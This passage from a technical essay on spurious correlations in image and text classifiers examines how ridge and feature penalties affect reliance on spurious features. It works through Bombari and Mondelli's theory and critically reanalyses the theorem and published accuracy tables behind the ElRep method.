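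These experiments probably understate how much a network changes when it loses a spurious feature completely. In the experiments on photographs and digit pairs, Khani and Liang withheld only the extra input, so the earrings and the second digit were still visible in the images.

Removing a spurious feature can harm the worst group. Khani and Liang gave a network hair colour and earrings as extra inputs, then removed hair colour. The network relied more on earrings, and accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.5%.

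Later work found a similar trade-off in much larger models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on datasets with increasing shares of examples containing spurious correlations. Accuracy rose on kinds of spurious correlation that were absent from the fine-tuning data, but fell on examples without spurious correlations. But each added example replaced a random one from the source benchmarks, so accuracy may have fallen because the models were trained on less ordinary data, rather than because they stopped using a useful cue.

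### How a penalty can create spurious reliance

Khani and Liang assume noiseless labels and fewer training examples than features. Bombari and Mondelli, in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study noisy labels and mostly assume more examples than features. They prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss can make the model use the spurious feature.

#### Measuring the reliance

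Split each input into a core part x_c and a spurious part x_s, with d numbers each. The label depends only on the core part:

$$y=x_c^\top\theta^*+\varepsilon$$

Here θ* holds the true weights and ε is random noise with variance σ². To measure how much a model f relies on the spurious part, Bombari and Mondelli combine x_s from one image with a core part x̃_c from another, drawn independently:

$$C=\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x_c,\,x_s),\;y\big)$$

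The label y belongs to the image that supplied x_s. For example, if we paste a truck onto the blue background of a boat photograph, y is "boat". C is positive if such backgrounds still shift the score towards "boat", and zero if the model ignores backgrounds.

#### From no penalty to a ridge penalty

Without a penalty, C is zero on average, however strongly the two parts are correlated. Let Z be the matrix of training inputs and Y the list of labels. If there are enough examples to invert ZᵀZ, least squares gives

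$$\hat\theta=(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top Y=\theta^*+(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top\varepsilon$$

with θ* extended by zeros for the spurious part. The last term is due to label noise and averages to zero.

A ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, changes this. Take one core and one spurious number, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be ρ. If the true weight on the core number is 1 and data are plentiful, the fitted weights are

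$$\theta_c=\frac{1+\lambda-\rho^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2},\qquad \theta_s=\frac{\rho\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2},\qquad C=\rho\,\theta_s$$

For ρ = 0.9, this gives:

| Penalty λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Reliance C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A small penalty favours splitting weight between two correlated inputs, because this lowers the sum of squared weights and barely changes the predictions. A very large penalty shrinks all the weights, and C as well.

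The reliance depends on how closely the two parts are related and how much the spurious part varies. At λ = 0.1, lowering the correlation from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces C from 0.20 to 0.03. Keeping the correlation at 0.9 and doubling the size of the spurious number raises C to 0.26. In higher dimensions, let S be the covariance of x_s that remains once x_c is known, which is 1 − ρ² in the small example. Bombari and Mondelli's bound on C grows as the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of x_s increases and as the smallest eigenvalue of S approaches zero. The bound therefore allows the most reliance when the background varies strongly along a few directions and the object nearly determines it.

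With limited data, the formulas hold approximately if a larger effective penalty τ replaces λ. For n examples whose inputs have covariance matrix Σ, τ is the solution of

$$1-\frac{\lambda}{\tau}=\frac1n\operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\big)$$

The right-hand side shrinks as n grows, so τ approaches λ. The same λ therefore acts as a stronger penalty on a small dataset. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and large n and d.

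#### Why the best penalty leaves some reliance

The proof of the trade-off compares how test loss and C change as the penalty grows:

1. A small penalty immediately reduces the error caused by label noise, while the bias it introduces grows only with τ². Test loss therefore falls at first.
2. Beyond some point the bias dominates and test loss rises.
3. Meanwhile C rises from zero, at least until τ reaches the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of S. That is 0.44 in the small example.
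4. If n is large enough compared with d, test loss starts to rise before C can start to fall. The penalty with the lowest test loss then lies where C is positive and still rising.

The proof also assumes that the core features are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

We can calculate the size of the effect by applying the paper's formulas to d independent copies of the pair, with ρ = 0.9, true weights of total length 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. The errors below exclude label noise.

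| Examples per core feature | Best λ | C at the best λ | Error at the best λ | Error with no penalty | Error with core features only, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.093 | 0.167 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0099 | 0.0104 | 0.0051 |

Dropping the penalty in order to avoid relying on spurious features raises the error by about 80% when there are five examples per core feature, but by only 5% when there are fifty.

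A regression that receives only the core features (last column) has the lowest error in both rows, so the spurious features are not useful in themselves. The trade-off arises because a ridge penalty applies equally to core and spurious weights, and someone who does not know which features are spurious can only make the whole penalty stronger or weaker. In the photographs with hidden birds, by contrast, the background provides information that nothing else can.

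#### Boats, trucks and wide networks

Bombari and Mondelli tested the theory on 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10. They treated the central 22 × 22 pixels as the core part and the border as the spurious part, and added varying amounts of noise to the border to make it harder to use. To measure C, they shuffled the centres among the borders. With λ fixed at 1, borders that varied along fewer dominant directions led to more reliance on the border and lower test loss. This agrees with the theory, although the division is crude, since a boat may extend into the border and the sea into the centre.

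A two-layer neural network still relied on the background without the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli explain this with a theorem about very wide networks in which only the last layer learns. Even without a penalty, such a network makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a positive ridge penalty λ. In one of their examples, the equivalent λ was about 0.05. High average accuracy under a penalty is therefore not evidence that a network relies less on the background.

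### What ElRep's theorem covers

Wen and colleagues base their claim of minimal cost on Theorem 5.1 of their paper. It concerns linear regression on T domains with n training examples each, and the labels in all the domains follow the same true weights θ* plus noise of scale σ. The method minimises half the mean squared error plus

$$\lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2$$

With high probability, the fitted weights θ̂ then satisfy

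$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(x_t^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\big)^2\Big]\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sigma R\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma}}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\kappa^4R^2\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma}{nT}\right)$$

Here x_t is a new input from domain t, R is the sum of the absolute values of the true weights, Σ is an upper bound on the domains' covariance matrices, and κ limits how extreme the inputs can be. Õ omits constants and logarithms. Both terms go to zero as n grows, so the predictions approach those of the true weights.

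The theorem is about regression with penalties on the weights, whereas ElRep penalises the features of a deep network. The theorem's setting has no backbone, nuclear norm or classification loss, and its second penalty is an unsquared norm.

More importantly, the penalties in the proof shrink as the dataset grows. Wen and colleagues set

$$\lambda_1=\frac{1}{nT}\Big\lVert\sum_t X_t^\top\varepsilon_t\Big\rVert_2,\qquad \lambda_2=2\lambda_1$$

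where X_t holds the inputs of domain t and ε_t the label noise. Both penalties are at most of order 1/√(nT), so quadrupling the data roughly halves them. They would be zero if the labels had no noise, and nobody can compute them in practice because the noise is unknown.

The effect of a fixed penalty doesn't disappear as the amount of data grows. With a single feature of variance 1 and a true weight of 1, the fitted weight approaches 1 − λ₁ − λ₂, which is 0.9 if the penalties add up to 0.1. The theorem therefore shows that the penalty does little harm if it shrinks fast enough as data is added, which is also true of many other penalties.

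The bound also does not compare ElRep with training without a penalty. Once examples greatly outnumber features, the error of ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, falls in proportion to 1/(nT), faster than the first term of the bound. Wen and colleagues note that the bound for a nuclear-norm penalty alone differs from ElRep's only in its constants.

### ElRep's published averages

The experiments are a more direct test. The table gives the average accuracy Wen and colleagues report without and with ElRep. They do not state how they weight the groups in the average.

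| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1% → 89.5% | 94.8% → 95.5% | 92.2% → 91.5% |
| Upweighting | 95.1% → 92.5% | 92.9% → 92.4% | – |
| Subsampling | 89.2% → 90.8% | 91.3% → 91.1% | 83.7% → 82.1% |
| Group DRO | 93.2% → 92.9% | 90.5% → 92.8% | 89.6% → 79.0% |
| PDE | 92.4% → 91.6% | 92.0% → 92.4% | 86.3% → 80.7% |

Average accuracy fell in 10 of the 14 comparisons and rose in four. The median change was a loss of only 0.6 points, but three of the losses exceeded five points.

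#### Waterbirds

The fall from 97.1% to 89.5% for ERM is probably an artefact of comparing two kinds of average. The ERM baseline has a worst-group accuracy of 70.0%. Even if its worst group is one of the two smallest, with 642 test images each, the network makes about 193 errors there. Those errors alone keep accuracy over all 5,794 test images to at most 96.7%, so 97.1% cannot be a plain average over the test set. An average that weights each group by its share of the training set can easily be that high.

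ElRep's 89.5% appears to be a plain average over the test images. If it were weighted by each group's share of the training data, it would imply implausibly many errors on majority images. For example, a network with 98% accuracy on majority images and 81% on minority ones would have a plain test average of 89.5%, but its weighted average would be 97.1%, the same as the ERM baseline. With accuracies of 96% and 83%, the plain average would still be 89.5% and the weighted average would be 95.3%.

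Wen and colleagues' run with weight decay on the head and no feature penalty supports this explanation, since it averaged 89.7%, only 0.2 points above ElRep. Liu and colleagues report a similar average of 90.7% for plain ERM. Adding ElRep to ERM therefore probably lowers average accuracy on Waterbirds by between zero and two points. The other Waterbirds rows may contain the same mismatch, but the two averages differ less when the groups have similar accuracies.

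#### CelebA

On CelebA, the choice of weighting matters little, and the results support the claim better. ERM's average accuracy rose by 0.7 points with ElRep. But Wen and colleagues' weight-decay run averaged 95.8%, so the rise probably comes from their training set-up or from regularisation in general. Compared with that run, ElRep's average accuracy was 0.3 points lower and its worst-group accuracy was 7.8 points higher.

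The largest rise in the table, 2.3 points for group DRO, may be a copying error. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), which introduced PDE and supplied many of the baselines, gives group DRO the same worst-group accuracy of 86.3% but an average of 92.9% instead of 90.5%. Using 92.9% turns the rise into a loss of 0.1 points.

#### CivilComments

The losses on CivilComments are harder to explain by weighting. Wen and colleagues very likely used the full dataset throughout, because ERM with ElRep averaged 91.5%, close to the 92.2% baseline. Some papers use a smaller version, on which Park and colleagues list averages of 85.4% for ERM and 81.8% for group DRO. ERM with ElRep should also have averaged about 85% if it had been tested on that version.

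With both penalties, group DRO's average accuracy fell by 10.6 points, while its worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1. Random variation is not a plausible cause of the fall, since the standard deviations of the two averages are 0.5 and 0.7 points. Average accuracy also fell with each penalty alone, to 78.2% with the Frobenius norm and 79.2% with the nuclear norm.

Part of the drop in average accuracy may come from when training stopped, because Wen and colleagues chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy alone. In the original PDE experiments on CivilComments, average accuracy rose from 78.8% after the first, group-balanced stage to 86.3% at the end, while worst-group accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 71.5%. PDE with ElRep averaged 80.7%, as might happen if its best checkpoint came earlier. Training settings can matter just as much. In the same paper, group DRO on Waterbirds reached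 93.2% average and 86.7% worst-group accuracy with a low learning rate and strong weight decay. With a higher rate and weaker decay, its average accuracy was 97.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 77.3%.

The penalties may also have made the network label more comments as toxic, just as stronger penalties on CelebA led to more predictions of "blond". Toxic comments are the rarer class, so this would raise accuracy on small toxic groups and cause many errors on harmless comments. Accuracy by class on CivilComments would show whether this happened, but Wen and colleagues do not report it. Either way, the published combination misclassifies about one more comment in ten than the group DRO baseline does.

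When Park and colleagues added ElRep to group DRO, average accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.9% on MetaShift and from 73.5% to 50.3% on ColorMNIST. They used much stronger penalties than ElRep is intended to have, so these drops do not measure its effect on average accuracy at the intended strength.
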